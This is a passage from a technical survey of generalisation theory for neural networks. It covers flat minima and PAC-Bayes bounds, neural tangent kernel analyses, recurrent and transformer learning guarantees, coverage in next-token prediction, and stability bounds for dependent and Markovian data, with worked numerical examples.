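Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that *flat minima*, where the loss rises slowly in all directions, generalise better than sharp ones. PAC-Bayes bounds give a reason. In a flat region, the cloud $P$ can be wide without raising the training risk much, and a wide cloud has a smaller penalty because it specifies the weights less precisely. Noise of width $s$ raises the training risk by about $s^2/2$ times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The virtual-noise bound of Neu and colleagues also has a smaller penalty if the final weights lie in a flat region, and they write that it lends "some minimal credence" to the theory. The bound does not explain why SGD would end up in such a region.

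Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that flatness depends on how we write down the network. Consider a model with two weights that predicts $abx$ and has to output 1 at $x = 1$. Its squared loss is $(ab-1)^2$. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(100, 0.01)$ give the same function and so the same risk on any data. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in both weights raises the average loss by 0.0002 at $(1, 1)$ and by 1 at $(100, 0.01)$. The same rescaling is possible in ReLU networks, where we can multiply the weights entering a unit by 100 and divide those leaving it by 100 without changing the function. Sharpness measured in this way therefore cannot by itself determine how well a function generalises.

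The objection does not invalidate the bounds. At $(100, 0.01)$ we can use less noise for $b$ and more for $a$, which keeps the loss as insensitive to noise as before. The divergence would also be unchanged if we rescaled the prior, but we have to fix the prior before training. The rescaled model is therefore further from the prior and gets a weaker guarantee, although it computes the same function. Flatness supports a guarantee only relative to a prior, and a bound for SGD would have to show that training reaches weights that are flat on the prior's scale.

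### Large information with a small gap

*Conditional mutual information*, introduced by Steinke and Zakynthinou in 2020, is another way to avoid infinite values. We draw $n$ pairs of examples and flip a coin for each pair to decide which example to train on. The conditional mutual information is the amount of information the trained weights contain about the coin flips, given all the pairs. There are only $n$ flips, so it is at most $n\ln 2$ nats.

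Even this measure can be large for a model with almost no generalisation gap, such as Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, for which uniform convergence fails. The classifier's output is much larger on a training point than on a new one, so the outputs show which example of each pair was used for training, and the conditional information is close to its maximum of $n\ln 2$.

These bounds can fail in the same way for gradient descent on convex losses. If the gradients and weights are bounded and the steps are suitable, stability arguments guarantee an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$. According to Peng and colleagues, Haghifam and colleagues constructed problems of this kind in 2023 where the standard information bounds stay above a positive constant however large $n$ is. This holds for PAC-Bayes bounds, bounds based on both kinds of mutual information, and versions with Gaussian noise.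 In 2024 Attias and colleagues showed that choosing a better algorithm cannot avoid this failure for conditional mutual information, because on some of these problems every accurate learner must reveal a lot about its training data.

The information can be large because it includes everything the weights reveal about the training data, whether or not it affects the loss. Peng and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the trained weights with their average over all possible replacements of one training example. That average contains no information about the example beyond what the other examples provide, and for a stable algorithm it is close to the actual weights. The information term in the proof is therefore zero, and the bound on the expected gap depends only on stability. It matches the stability bound of Bassily and colleagues up to a constant, so it is also vacuous for ordinary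 step sizes.

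## Bounds from following the training dynamics

Some theorists work out where gradient descent goes, whereas stability bounds allow for the worst path training could take and information bounds count all the information the weights contain about the data. If training ends in a small region around the random starting weights, only the capacity of that region matters, however many functions the whole network could represent. This approach requires training equations simple enough to solve, and the best-known case is a very wide network.

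### The neural tangent kernel

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units,

$$f(x; w) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r \max\{0,\, w_r\cdot x\}.$$

The $n$ training examples are independent, and each input is a vector with Euclidean norm 1. The setting has no sequences or embeddings. Full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss trains the vectors $w_r$, which start as Gaussians with a small spread. The signs $a_r = \pm1$ are chosen at random and stay fixed during training.

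In a wide network of this kind, each unit barely moves. If every unit moves by about $1/\sqrt m$, each move changes the output by up to $1/m$, so together they can change it by 1. The total distance is $\sqrt{m \cdot 1/m} = 1$, whatever the width. A ReLU unit's output is linear in its weights until its input changes sign, and this rarely happens. If the weights start with a spread of 0.1 and a unit moves by 0.0001, the probability that it switches on or off for a given input is below one in a thousand. Throughout training, the network therefore stays close to its linearisation,

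$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla_w f(x; w_0)\cdot(w - w_0).$$

This is a linear model whose features are the gradients at the starting weights. The inner product of two inputs' features is the *neural tangent kernel*, a term that Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. For this network, as the width grows, the kernel between training inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ approaches

$$H_{ij} = \frac{x_i\cdot x_j\,\big(\pi - \arccos(x_i\cdot x_j)\big)}{2\pi},$$

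which is $\tfrac12$ for identical inputs and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Let $u_k$ be the vector of predictions on the training set after $k$ steps, and $y$ the vector of labels. A gradient step of size $\eta$ then changes the errors according to

$$u_{k+1} - y = (I - \eta H)(u_k - y).$$

Along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, each step multiplies the error by $1-\eta\lambda_i$, so the network quickly fits labels that lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. On two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR, Arora and colleagues found that the true labels align well with those eigenvectors, whereas random labels are spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. This explains why networks fit random labels more slowly in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

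### From distance to a bound

Gradient descent only ever adds multiples of the training examples' gradients to the weights. In the linear model, the total change is therefore a combination of these gradients with some coefficients $c$. To fit the labels from an initial output of about zero, the coefficients must satisfy $Hc = y$. The squared distance travelled is then

$$c^\top H c = y^\top H^{-1} y.$$

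The remaining step is to bound the capacity of the region within a distance $D$ of the start. Each feature vector has squared length $\tfrac12$, so the Rademacher complexity of the linear model on this region is at most $D/\sqrt{2n}$. For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the prediction, the gap is at most twice this complexity, plus a smaller term for the failure probability $\delta$. Since the training loss is essentially zero, the population risk is at most

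$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1} y}{n}} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln (n/(\lambda_0\delta))}{n}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $H$. The bound does not depend on the width or grow with further training. Its main term can also be computed from the data before training starts.

For labels $y = v\cdot x$ with a fixed unit vector $v$, Arora and colleagues prove that the distance is at most 3. With 10,000 examples, the first term is then at most 0.042. They obtain similar results for even powers of $v \cdot x$ and for sums of such functions. For random labels of $\pm1$, the average of $y^\top H^{-1}y$ is the sum of the inverse eigenvalues of $H$. The eigenvalues average $\tfrac12$, so this sum is at least $2n$ and the bound is about 2 or more, which is vacuous. In experiments, the first term and the test error rose together as Arora and colleagues randomised more of the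 labels.

However, even a little label noise can make the bound uninformative. If each label is flipped with probability 10%, its variance is 0.36, and the same calculation shows that the squared distance is at least $0.72n$. The bound is then about 1.2. The same problem would arise for a language model that fitted its training text exactly, because most contexts have several plausible continuations.

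The required width is also far larger than networks used in practice. The theorem on training speed assumes a width proportional to $n^7$, among other factors, so 10,000 examples would require about $10^{28}$ hidden units before constants.

### Other methods of tracking the weights

The linearisation can also improve stability bounds. If a network is nearly linear in its weights, a loss that is convex in the prediction is nearly convex in the weights, so two runs hardly separate when they see the same example. Cayci (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models*, applied this idea to a method that multiplies each batch gradient by the inverse of

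$$M_k = \alpha\sum_{t=0}^{k} J_t^\top J_t + \kappa I.$$

Here $J_t$ contains the gradients of the network's predictions on batch $t$, $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, and the damping $\kappa$ prevents division by very small numbers. The theorem covers deep feed-forward networks with smooth activations, trained on independent examples, so it does not involve sequences or embeddings.

If the network is wide enough that the linearisation error is negligible, the stability bound after $k$ batches of $B$ examples is of order $Bk/(\kappa n)$, the number of passes divided by the damping $\kappa$. More damping improves stability but slows training. With a fixed ratio of step size to $\alpha$, the damping leaves a term of order $\kappa$ in the training-error bound. After one full pass, the stability bound is of order $1/\kappa$ and this term is of order $\kappa$, so no choice of damping makes both small.

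Cayci also considers the favourable case in which the smallest eigenvalue of the accumulated sum keeps growing. A sum of $k$ batches has rank at most $Bk$, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero until the run has processed at least as many examples, counting repeats, as the network has weights. If there are more weights than training examples, the run has by then completed more than one pass, and the corresponding term of order $Bk/n$ in the bound on the distance between the runs is no longer small.

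Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, track only the sizes of the two weight matrices. With step size $\eta$ and a weight penalty $\mu$, the sum of the sizes grows by a factor of at most $1 + (1-\mu)\eta$ per step. For $\eta = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.1$, this bound allows the sum to grow by a factor of nearly 8,000 over 1,000 steps.

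They obtain a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ if the $n$ points used for evaluation are independent of the training data, as in a test set. Without that assumption, the rate is $n^{-1/(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})}$, where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and ten classes, halving such a bound would require $2^{794}$ times as many examples. Knowing only the size of the weights is therefore not enough to get a useful bound. Arora and colleagues get a much better rate because they also know that the weights stay close to a particular starting point, around which the network is nearly linear.

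### One recurrent unit for every position

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and summarises what it has read in a hidden state $h_\ell$, a vector of $m$ numbers:

$$h_\ell = \max\{0,\; W h_{\ell-1} + A x_\ell\}, \qquad \text{output}_\ell = B h_\ell.$$

A recurrent network applies the same matrix $W$ at every position. Let $\beta$ be the largest factor by which one step can increase the norm of the hidden state. Earlier generalisation bounds grew like $\beta^L$ for sequences of length $L$. *Can SGD Learn Recurrent Neural Networks with Provable Generalization?* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2019) gives $\beta = \sqrt2$ for the usual random starting weights, so a sequence of 100 tokens contributes a factor of about $10^{15}$. Smaller starting weights can reduce $\beta$ to 1, but then the gradients vanish exponentially with sequence length.

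Allen-Zhu and Li analyse plain SGD on independent sequences, one sequence per step. Only $W$ is trained. The output matrix $B$ and the input matrix $A$, which plays the role of an embedding matrix, keep their random starting values. The goal is to do as well as the best function of the form

$$F_j(x) = \sum_{i<j}\sum_{r=1}^{p} \Phi_{i\to j,r}\big(w^*_{i\to j,r}\cdot x_i\big),$$

where $j$ is the output position, each $\Phi$ is a smooth function of one number, and each $w^*$ is a fixed direction. For several outputs per position, each output has its own functions.

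Each earlier token contributes separately, in a way that may depend on its position and the output's position. This class includes counting, for example to check whether a string contains as many a's as b's, and any sum of smooth two-layer networks that each read one earlier token. It excludes interactions between tokens, such as "not" reversing the effect of a later "good". Allen-Zhu and Li note this limitation and suggest that other architectures might overcome it.

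Let $C$ measure the complexity of the functions $\Phi$ at this sequence length, and let $d$ be the number of outputs per position. For a sufficiently small target error $\varepsilon$, the theorem requires a width $m$, a number of training sequences $N$ and a number of steps $T$ with

$$m \ge \mathrm{poly}(C, \tfrac1\varepsilon), \qquad N \ge \mathrm{poly}(C, \tfrac1\varepsilon, \ln m), \qquad T \approx \frac{p^2C^2\,\mathrm{poly}(L,d)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

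where "poly" stands for an unspecified polynomial and the formula for $T$ omits logarithmic factors. The step size is proportional to $1/m$. With high probability over the starting weights, the expected risk on new sequences, averaged over all steps of the run, is then at most $\varepsilon$ above the best risk in the class. The guarantee does not cover the final weights specifically.

If the functions $\Phi$ are polynomials of fixed degree, $C$ grows only polynomially with $L$, so all three requirements also grow polynomially. For functions such as sine or tanh, $C$ is about $L^{O(\ln(1/\varepsilon))}$, which Allen-Zhu and Li call almost polynomial. The number of sequences needed depends only logarithmically on the width. But the theorem leaves its exponents unspecified, so it gives no numerical guarantee for any actual network.

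The exponential factor disappears because the proof is based on typical hidden states near the random initialisation, whereas $\beta$ describes only the worst direction. Multiplying a typical state by the random matrix $W$ doubles its squared length, and the ReLU then removes about half, so the length stays roughly constant. Training moves $W$ by a distance proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, so in a wide enough network the length remains roughly constant during training. The outputs are then nearly linear in the change to $W$, and a capacity bound for linear models applies, as in the feed-forward case. The error of this approximation falls only as $m^{-1/6}$, so making it ten times smaller requires a million times the width.

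### How the network avoids interference

*Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* (2018) had already given a similar result for feed-forward networks, in which the hidden weights learn a single target function. In a recurrent network, one matrix has to learn a different function for each position. Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate the problem with "Juventus beats Barcelona" and "Barcelona beats Juventus". The network applies the same operation to "Juventus" in both sentences and receives no position numbers, yet it has to treat the two occurrences differently.

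Their solution uses the fact that the hidden state changes from position to position, even if the token is the same. To simplify the analysis, they scale down the token inputs. Hidden unit $k$ is active at position $i$ if

$$w_k\cdot h_{i-1} + a_k\cdot x_i \ge 0,$$

where $w_k$ and $a_k$ are its rows of $W$ and $A$. Usually the first term is much larger, so the hidden state decides whether the unit is active. For a few units, however, the first term happens to be almost zero at position $i$, and the token decides. At other positions, the first term is normally large again for these units, so their activity there contains almost no information about the current token.

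Each position therefore has its own small group of units that are sensitive to its token. If the group consists of the units for which $|w_k \cdot h_{i-1}|$ is at most $0.01/\sqrt m$, it contains about 0.6% of all units, or 5,600 out of a million. The proof keeps the groups independent of the data by defining them with the hidden states for a blank sequence, which are close to the real hidden states because the token inputs are small.

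The proof then constructs a change to $W$ that encodes the function for position $i$ in that position's group. A suitably weighted average of many units that switch on at random thresholds can approximate any smooth function $\Phi$ of the token. The paths from the hidden layer to different output positions are nearly uncorrelated, so a contribution meant for output 7 has almost no effect on output 8. The full change is the sum of these pieces, which interfere little with each other if the network is wide enough.

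The loss is convex in the outputs, and the outputs are nearly linear in the change to $W$, so the standard analysis of SGD implies that training does almost as well as this matrix, without having to find it. The network can therefore distinguish AAAB from AABA. The proof doesn't show that the network could learn better embeddings at the same time, because $A$ never changes.

### Learning features

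The kernel argument does not cover feature learning. In the linearised model, the random initial weights fix the features, and training only determines how to combine them. Training a practical network also changes what its hidden layers represent, including which tokens the attention layers select in a transformer.

The linearisation can fail badly for attention. Suppose an attention layer initially gives equal weight to 100 tokens and must learn to put a weight of 0.99 on one of them. Under the softmax, that token's score must rise by $\ln(99 \cdot 99) \approx 9.2$ relative to the others. At the start, the token's weight increases by only 0.0099 per unit of score, so the linearised layer would give it a weight of 0.10 after the same change.

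*Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (2026) studies one-layer transformers whose features are not all fixed during training. In each task, a simpler model called the "teacher" produces the correct answers. One task requires the transformer to select certain tokens and average them. The paper proves that gradient descent recovers teachers from a general class, and that the population loss falls like $1/T$ after $T$ steps, with matching upper and lower bounds. The inputs are vectors, so the transformer does not have to learn a table of word embeddings.

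*One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also follows the training of softmax attention. The transformer provably learns to find the examples in its context closest to a query, and the loss converges to zero. The analysis keeps the value matrix, which determines what each selected token contributes, fixed throughout training and applies gradient descent directly to the population loss, as if there were an unlimited supply of independent contexts. There is therefore no generalisation gap to bound. A guarantee for a finite training set would also have to control the difference between the training and population gradients.

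### Next-token prediction and sequence length

In next-token prediction, giving each position its own weights prevents training at one position from interfering with training at another. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) does this for sequences that contain the product of $d$ random signs. SGD trains a separate linear predictor for each position on fixed features, using independent sequences. The proof divides the allowed error and failure probability among the predictors, then combines their guarantees into one for whole sequences. It relies on the predictors having separate weights, whereas a language model uses the same weights at every position.

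Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, analysed a model that does share its weights across positions. The data are independent pairs of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $H$ tokens. The model gives the next token a probability proportional to

$$\exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x, y_1,\dots,y_h)\big).$$

Training adjusts only $\theta$, whose length is at most 1. The feature map $\phi$ is fixed, which corresponds to freezing a transformer's embeddings and all its layers except the last. The cross-entropy is then convex in $\theta$. Chen and colleagues also assume that some $\theta$ gives the true probabilities.

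Their main quantity is not the risk but the *coverage profile*, the probability that a true response is at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under the data distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

The coverage profile matters when someone samples about $N$ responses from the model and keeps the best one. Lower values are better: a coverage profile of 0.02 at $N = 100$ means that the model gives 2% of responses a probability at least 100 times too low.

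Coverage can be good even if the cross-entropy is infinite. Suppose an answer has probability 0.001 and the training set has 500 examples. The answer is missing from the training set with probability 61%, in which case a model that copies the training frequencies assigns it probability zero. The model's cross-entropy is then infinite, but its coverage profile is only 0.001.

The excess risk $D$ of a whole response, measured in nats, bounds coverage through $\mathrm{Cov}_N \le D/(\ln N - 1)$ for $N > e$. But excess risk adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has $D = 10$, and for $N = 100$ the bound is 2.8, which is vacuous because $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is a probability. In experiments with transformers on a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that $D$ at the end of training grew in proportion to the response length, while the coverage profile did not.

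For a single pass of SGD with one response per step, they prove that the coverage profile, averaged over the $T$ checkpoints, is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\ln N}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_*^2}{T}} + \frac{b^2H}{T}\right).$$

Here $b$ is the maximum length of a feature vector. The term $\sigma_*^2$ is the sum over positions of the features' variance given the preceding tokens. It is small if most tokens are nearly certain given their context, so it acts as an effective response length.

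The second term depends on the full length $H$, and no constant step size avoids this dependence. For any such step size, Chen and colleagues construct a data source with $\sigma_* \le 1$ on which, with probability at least one half, every checkpoint has a coverage profile of at least a constant times $\min\{H/(T\ln N),\, 1\}$. This happens because the gradient of the whole response grows with $H$ for some prompts, so the steps must be small to avoid divergence. The model then learns slowly from other prompts, whose gradients are small.

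The bound on $D$, the excess risk over a whole response, grows with the response length $H$. Dividing it by $H$ gives a bound on the excess risk per token that does not grow with length. A model can therefore have a low loss per token and still be unreliable on long responses.

*Gradient normalisation* removes the dependence on $H$. The algorithm averages the gradient $g$ over a batch of $K$ fresh responses and moves by $\eta\, g/(\nu + \|g\|)$, where $\nu$ is a small positive constant, so no step is longer than $\eta$. With suitable settings, the average coverage profile is at most of order

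$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_*^2}{T\ln N}} + \frac{b^2}{T} + \frac{b}{K\ln N}.$$

For $H = 1{,}000$ and $T = 100{,}000$, the term $b^2H/T$ in the bound for plain SGD is $0.01b^2$, while the corresponding term for normalised SGD, $b^2/T$, is $0.00001b^2$. This improvement requires larger batches, because normalising the gradient of a single response would bias the average step. The number of responses needed for a coverage profile of $\varepsilon$ can therefore grow like $1/\varepsilon^3$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the maximum-likelihood model.

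Chen and colleagues prove that the bound on the excess risk of the whole response also no longer depends on the length $H$ if the model updates $\theta$ after every token, both during training and while generating a response, and restores the trained weights before the next prompt. The guarantee doesn't cover a model whose weights stay fixed during generation.

Chen and colleagues suggest that Adam may have a similar advantage over plain SGD, since it also rescales the gradients. They describe this as speculative and prove no bound for Adam.

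## Training data whose examples depend on one another

The proof that a stable algorithm has a small generalisation gap replaces a training point $z_i$ with a new, independent one. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2010) point out in *Stability Bounds for Stationary ϕ-mixing and β-mixing Processes* that this step can fail for dependent examples. Suppose each token is an example and a text begins "The Danube flows through Vienna. In Vienna, the river". Replacing the first "Vienna" with a random token from the corpus might give "The Danube flows through seven. In Vienna, the river". The source would hardly ever produce this text, because the later tokens continue the original sentence. A model trained on such texts can therefore have a different expected loss from one trained on real text.

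Stability alone cannot make up for dependence between examples. Suppose someone flips a fair coin once and writes down the result, 0 or 1, a million times. An algorithm predicts the average of its training numbers, and its loss is the squared error. Changing one number moves the average by at most a millionth, so the algorithm is extremely stable. Its training risk is zero, but its expected loss on a new coin flip is $\tfrac12$. The million examples contain no more information about the coin than a single flip, and shuffling them does not change that.

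### Mixing

Most theorems for dependent data assume that the dependence fades with distance. They also assume that the sequence is *stationary*, meaning that a stretch of a given length has the same distribution wherever it starts. Let $A$ be any event that concerns only what happens at least $k$ steps after the observed past. Two coefficients measure how much the past still matters:

$$\beta(k) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{past}}\Big[\sup_A \big|\Pr(A\mid \text{past}) - \Pr(A)\big|\Big], \qquad \varphi(k) = \sup_{\text{past},\,A} \big|\Pr(A\mid \text{past}) - \Pr(A)\big|.$$

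The function $\beta(k)$ is unrelated to the smoothness constant $\beta$. It averages over pasts, whereas $\varphi(k)$ takes the worst one. If one past in a million determines the future and the others do not affect it, $\varphi(k)$ is close to 1 but $\beta(k)$ is only about a millionth. A sequence is *β-mixing* or *φ-mixing* if the corresponding coefficient goes to zero as $k$ grows. Mixing is *algebraic* if the coefficient falls like $k^{-r}$ for some $r > 0$, and *exponential* if it falls exponentially.

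In a Markov chain, the next state depends on the past only through the current state. Its *mixing time* $\tau$ is the number of steps after which, from any starting state, the probability of every event is within $\tfrac14$ of its long-run value. After $l\tau$ steps the difference is at most $2^{-l}$. For example, in a two-state chain that switches with probability 1% at each step, all probabilities are within $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.98^k$ of their long-run values after $k$ steps, so the mixing time is 35 steps.

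### Cutting the sequence into blocks

Yu (1994), in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences*, used mixing to apply the theory of independent data to dependent sequences. The technique, which goes back to Sergei Bernstein in 1927, is to cut the sequence into blocks and discard every second one. The points inside a remaining block still depend on each other, but the remaining blocks are nearly independent of one another if the discarded blocks are long enough.

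The error of treating them as independent has a simple bound. Let $h$ be any function of $\mu$ remaining blocks with values between 0 and 1, and let $b$ be the length of the gaps. Then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ind}}[h]\big| \le (\mu - 1)\,\beta(b),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ind}}$ is the expectation for independent blocks with the same distributions. The proof replaces one block at a time, and each replacement costs at most $\beta(b)$. If we take $h$ to be 1 when a bound fails and 0 otherwise, the failure probability for the real blocks is at most $(\mu-1)\beta(b)$ higher than for independent ones.

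As a rule of thumb, a million tokens with a mixing time of 1,000 have an *effective sample size* of about 1,000, meaning they give about as precise an estimate of a model's loss as 1,000 independent tokens. For a fixed language model with a smoothed loss of at most 15.4 nats, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of error of 0.02 nats with a million independent tokens and 0.66 nats with 1,000.

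A rigorous calculation is less favourable, because tokens one mixing time apart can still be noticeably dependent. If we keep one token in every 13,000, the dependence across each gap is at most $2^{-13}$, and treating the 76 kept tokens as independent adds less than one percentage point to the failure probability. The margin is then 2.4 nats. With shorter gaps, the extra failure probability soon becomes too large.

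Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024) note in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* that dividing the sample size by the block length is the right correction only in the worst case, where the sequence repeats every data point for the length of a block. Most sequences contain more information than that, but a proof based on blocking and Hoeffding's inequality cannot use the extra information.

### A stability theorem for mixing data

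Mohri and Rostamizadeh used gaps to repair the exchange step. Before exchanging $z_i$, they remove up to $b$ points on either side of it, and another $b$ points at the end of the training set, next to the test point. A stable algorithm produces nearly the same model without these points. The exchanged point is now almost independent of the remaining data, so the original argument works again. If removing one example changes the loss by at most $\varepsilon$ and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the expected generalisation gap is at most

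$$(6b+2)\,\varepsilon + 3\beta(b).$$

Suppose there are a million examples, $\varepsilon$ is one millionth, and $\beta(k) = 2^{-k/1000}$. With $b = 8{,}000$, the bound is about 0.06, compared with 0.000002 for independent data. Both numbers assume a very stable algorithm. For one pass of SGD on a smooth convex loss with $L = 1$ and steps of size $1/\sqrt n$, the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, which considers replacing an example instead of removing it, gives $\varepsilon = 0.002$. With that value, the bound is vacuous for every choice of $b$.

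Their main theorem holds with high probability and uses $\varphi$-mixing. It covers the continuation risk, in which the test point comes directly after the training sequence, whereas earlier work had assumed that test points were independent of the training data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most

$$(6b+2)\varepsilon + 6\varphi(b) + \Big(1 + 2\sum_{i=1}^n \varphi(i)\Big)\Big(2(b+2)\varepsilon + 2\varphi(b) + \frac1n\Big)\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(2/\delta)}{2}}.$$

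For independent data we can set $b$ and $\varphi$ to zero, which gives the bound of Bousquet and Elisseeff. With dependent data the theorem is much weaker than the rule of thumb suggests. If $\varepsilon = 1/n$, about 4,600 independent examples are enough for a bound of 0.1 at 95% confidence. The rule of thumb divides the number of dependent examples by the mixing time, so for a mixing time of 1,000 it suggests that 4.6 million are enough. For $\varphi(k) = 2^{-k/1000}$ and the best choice of $b$, the theorem requires about $2 \times 10^{19}$ examples.

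Under algebraic mixing, the bound shrinks only if $r > 1$. With $\varepsilon$ of order $1/n$, the rate is $n^{-(r-1)/(2(r+1))}$, which is $n^{-1/4}$ for $r = 3$ and approaches the usual $n^{-1/2}$ only for very large $r$. A second theorem assumes only β-mixing and gives a slower rate, with half this exponent.

Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, use a weaker condition that requires only the loss to mix, not the data. For every setting $w$ of the weights, the expected loss on a data point, given everything up to $d$ steps earlier, may fall below the population risk by at most some small $\rho_d$. For example, if the loss is a quantity drawn independently at each step plus 0.01 times a slowly varying one between 0 and 1, then $\rho_d$ is at most 0.01 for every $d$, even if $\beta(k)$ stays large for thousands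 of steps. They use a variant of the online-to-batch conversion to bound the expected gap by $\rho_d$ plus the average regret of an online learner that receives each example $d$ steps late.

This condition is of limited help for language models because it must hold for every $w$ in the class, including weights that predict only chess text. The loss of such a model depends on the current topic, so the loss mixes no faster than the topics do.

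### Independent data in a dependent order

Dependence can also come from the training algorithm. The examples may be drawn independently while SGD visits them in an order where each choice depends on the previous one. This happens, for instance, when different computers store different parts of the dataset and the model moves from one computer to a neighbouring one. *Stability and Generalization for Markov Chain Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2022) analyses this case. The original exchange argument remains valid here because the examples themselves are independent, although the results are easy to confuse with bounds for dependent data.

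Wang and colleagues train on $n$ independent examples, and a Markov chain chooses which one SGD uses at each step. To bound stability, they replace each of the $n$ examples in turn and average the resulting distances between the final weights. Whatever the order, each step uses exactly one example, so it directly affects only one of the $n$ comparisons. For a smooth convex loss with Lipschitz constant $L$ and suitable step sizes, the average distance is therefore at most

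$$\frac{2L}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t,$$

as with random sampling. This holds for any visiting order that does not depend on the data, even if the chain never reaches some examples.

The order does affect the training risk, because SGD cannot fit examples it rarely visits. If the chain is symmetric and eventually visits all examples equally often, Wang and colleagues prove an excess risk of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n\,\ln(1/\lambda)}$$

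for the averaged weights, up to a factor of $\sqrt{\ln n}$ for smooth losses. The number $\lambda$ lies between $\tfrac12$ and 1 and is close to 1 for slow chains. Smooth losses need about $n$ steps and losses with kinks about $n^2$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the rate is essentially the $1/\sqrt n$ of random sampling.

A slow chain can make the bound useless. Suppose 1,000 examples form a circle, and at each step SGD stays at the current example, moves left or moves right, each with probability one third. In 1,000 steps, it typically visits only about 40 different examples. Here $\ln(1/\lambda)$ is about 0.0000066, and the bound is in the thousands even before constants are included.

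This result could cover a training run that goes through independent documents in order of topic, if the loss were convex. It does not cover the dependence between tokens within a document.

### What SGD loses on a Markov chain

Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020), in *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, ask how much of the loss in sample size from dependent data is unavoidable. The inputs $x_t$ come from a Markov chain with mixing time $\tau$. A linear model with $d$ weights predicts $y_t$, and the goal is a low squared error on an independent input from the chain's long-run distribution. The best linear model leaves errors with variance $\sigma^2$.

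If those errors can depend on the input, every algorithm has an excess risk of at least order $\tau\sigma^2d/n$ on some problem, compared with $\sigma^2d/n$ for independent data. For $d = 100$, $\sigma = 1$, $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\tau = 1{,}000$, these expressions are 0.1 and 0.0001. A chain that stays in one state for 1,000 steps may repeat the same error 1,000 times, and the repetitions then add no information. If the errors are instead independent noise, repeated visits to one input still help because the noise averages out.

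| Errors of the best linear model | Lowest possible order of the noise term | SGD with a constant step size | Method that attains it, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| May depend on the input | $\tau\sigma^2d/n$ | Can keep a permanent bias | Use one example in about $\tau\log n$ |
| Independent noise | $\sigma^2d/n$ | $\tau\sigma^2d/n$ in the worst case | Train interleaved copies and average them |

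When errors depend on the inputs, SGD with a constant step size can remain biased however long it runs. The bias is proportional to the step size, and averaging the weights does not remove it. Discarding most of the data works better. For independent noise, Bresler and colleagues run $K$ copies of SGD, with $K$ somewhat larger than the mixing time. The first copy reads examples $1, K+1, 2K+1$ and so on, the second starts at example 2, and the final model is the average of all $K$ copies. Each copy therefore trains on nearly independent examples, and together the copies use all the data.

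The table omits the error from starting at the wrong weights. On the hardest chains, this error falls about $\tau$ times more slowly than with independent data, for any algorithm and any kind of noise.

Bresler and colleagues also found a special case in which an algorithm can do better. Each input is a slightly perturbed copy of the previous one, $x_{t+1} = \sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}\,x_t + \epsilon g_t$, where $g_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise. Their algorithm stores a long stretch of examples and draws from it at random, a technique known in reinforcement learning as *experience replay*. This reduces the factor $\tau$ to about $\sqrt\tau$. The theorem requires $\epsilon \le 0.21$, stretches of at least $\epsilon^{-7}$ examples, and a dimension of at least the fourth power of the stretch length. Ignoring constants, the dimension must therefore be at least about $10^{19}$. Simulations with only ten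 dimensions also showed a clear advantage, so such a large dimension may be needed only for the proof.

### Keeping the full sample size

The case of independent noise suggests that dependent inputs need not reduce the sample size. Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, prove this for many nonlinear models. They assume that

$$y_t = f_*(x_t) + \text{noise}_t,$$

where the noise has mean zero given everything that came before it, and the true function $f_*$ belongs to the model class. The learner picks the function with the lowest squared error on the training sequence. Its excess risk then has two parts. The main part is of the same order as for independent data and does not contain the mixing time. The second part does depend on mixing but shrinks faster, so it matters only during an initial *burn-in* period.

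The proof needs the training sequence to reveal any function that differs substantially from $f_*$. A slowly mixing sequence might miss a difference confined to a few rare inputs, so Ziemann and Tu exclude functions of this kind. Writing $g = f - f_*$ and $\|g\|_p$ for the $p$-th root of the average of $|g(x_t)|^p$, they require

$$\|g\|_4^4 \le C\,\|g\|_2^{2\alpha}$$

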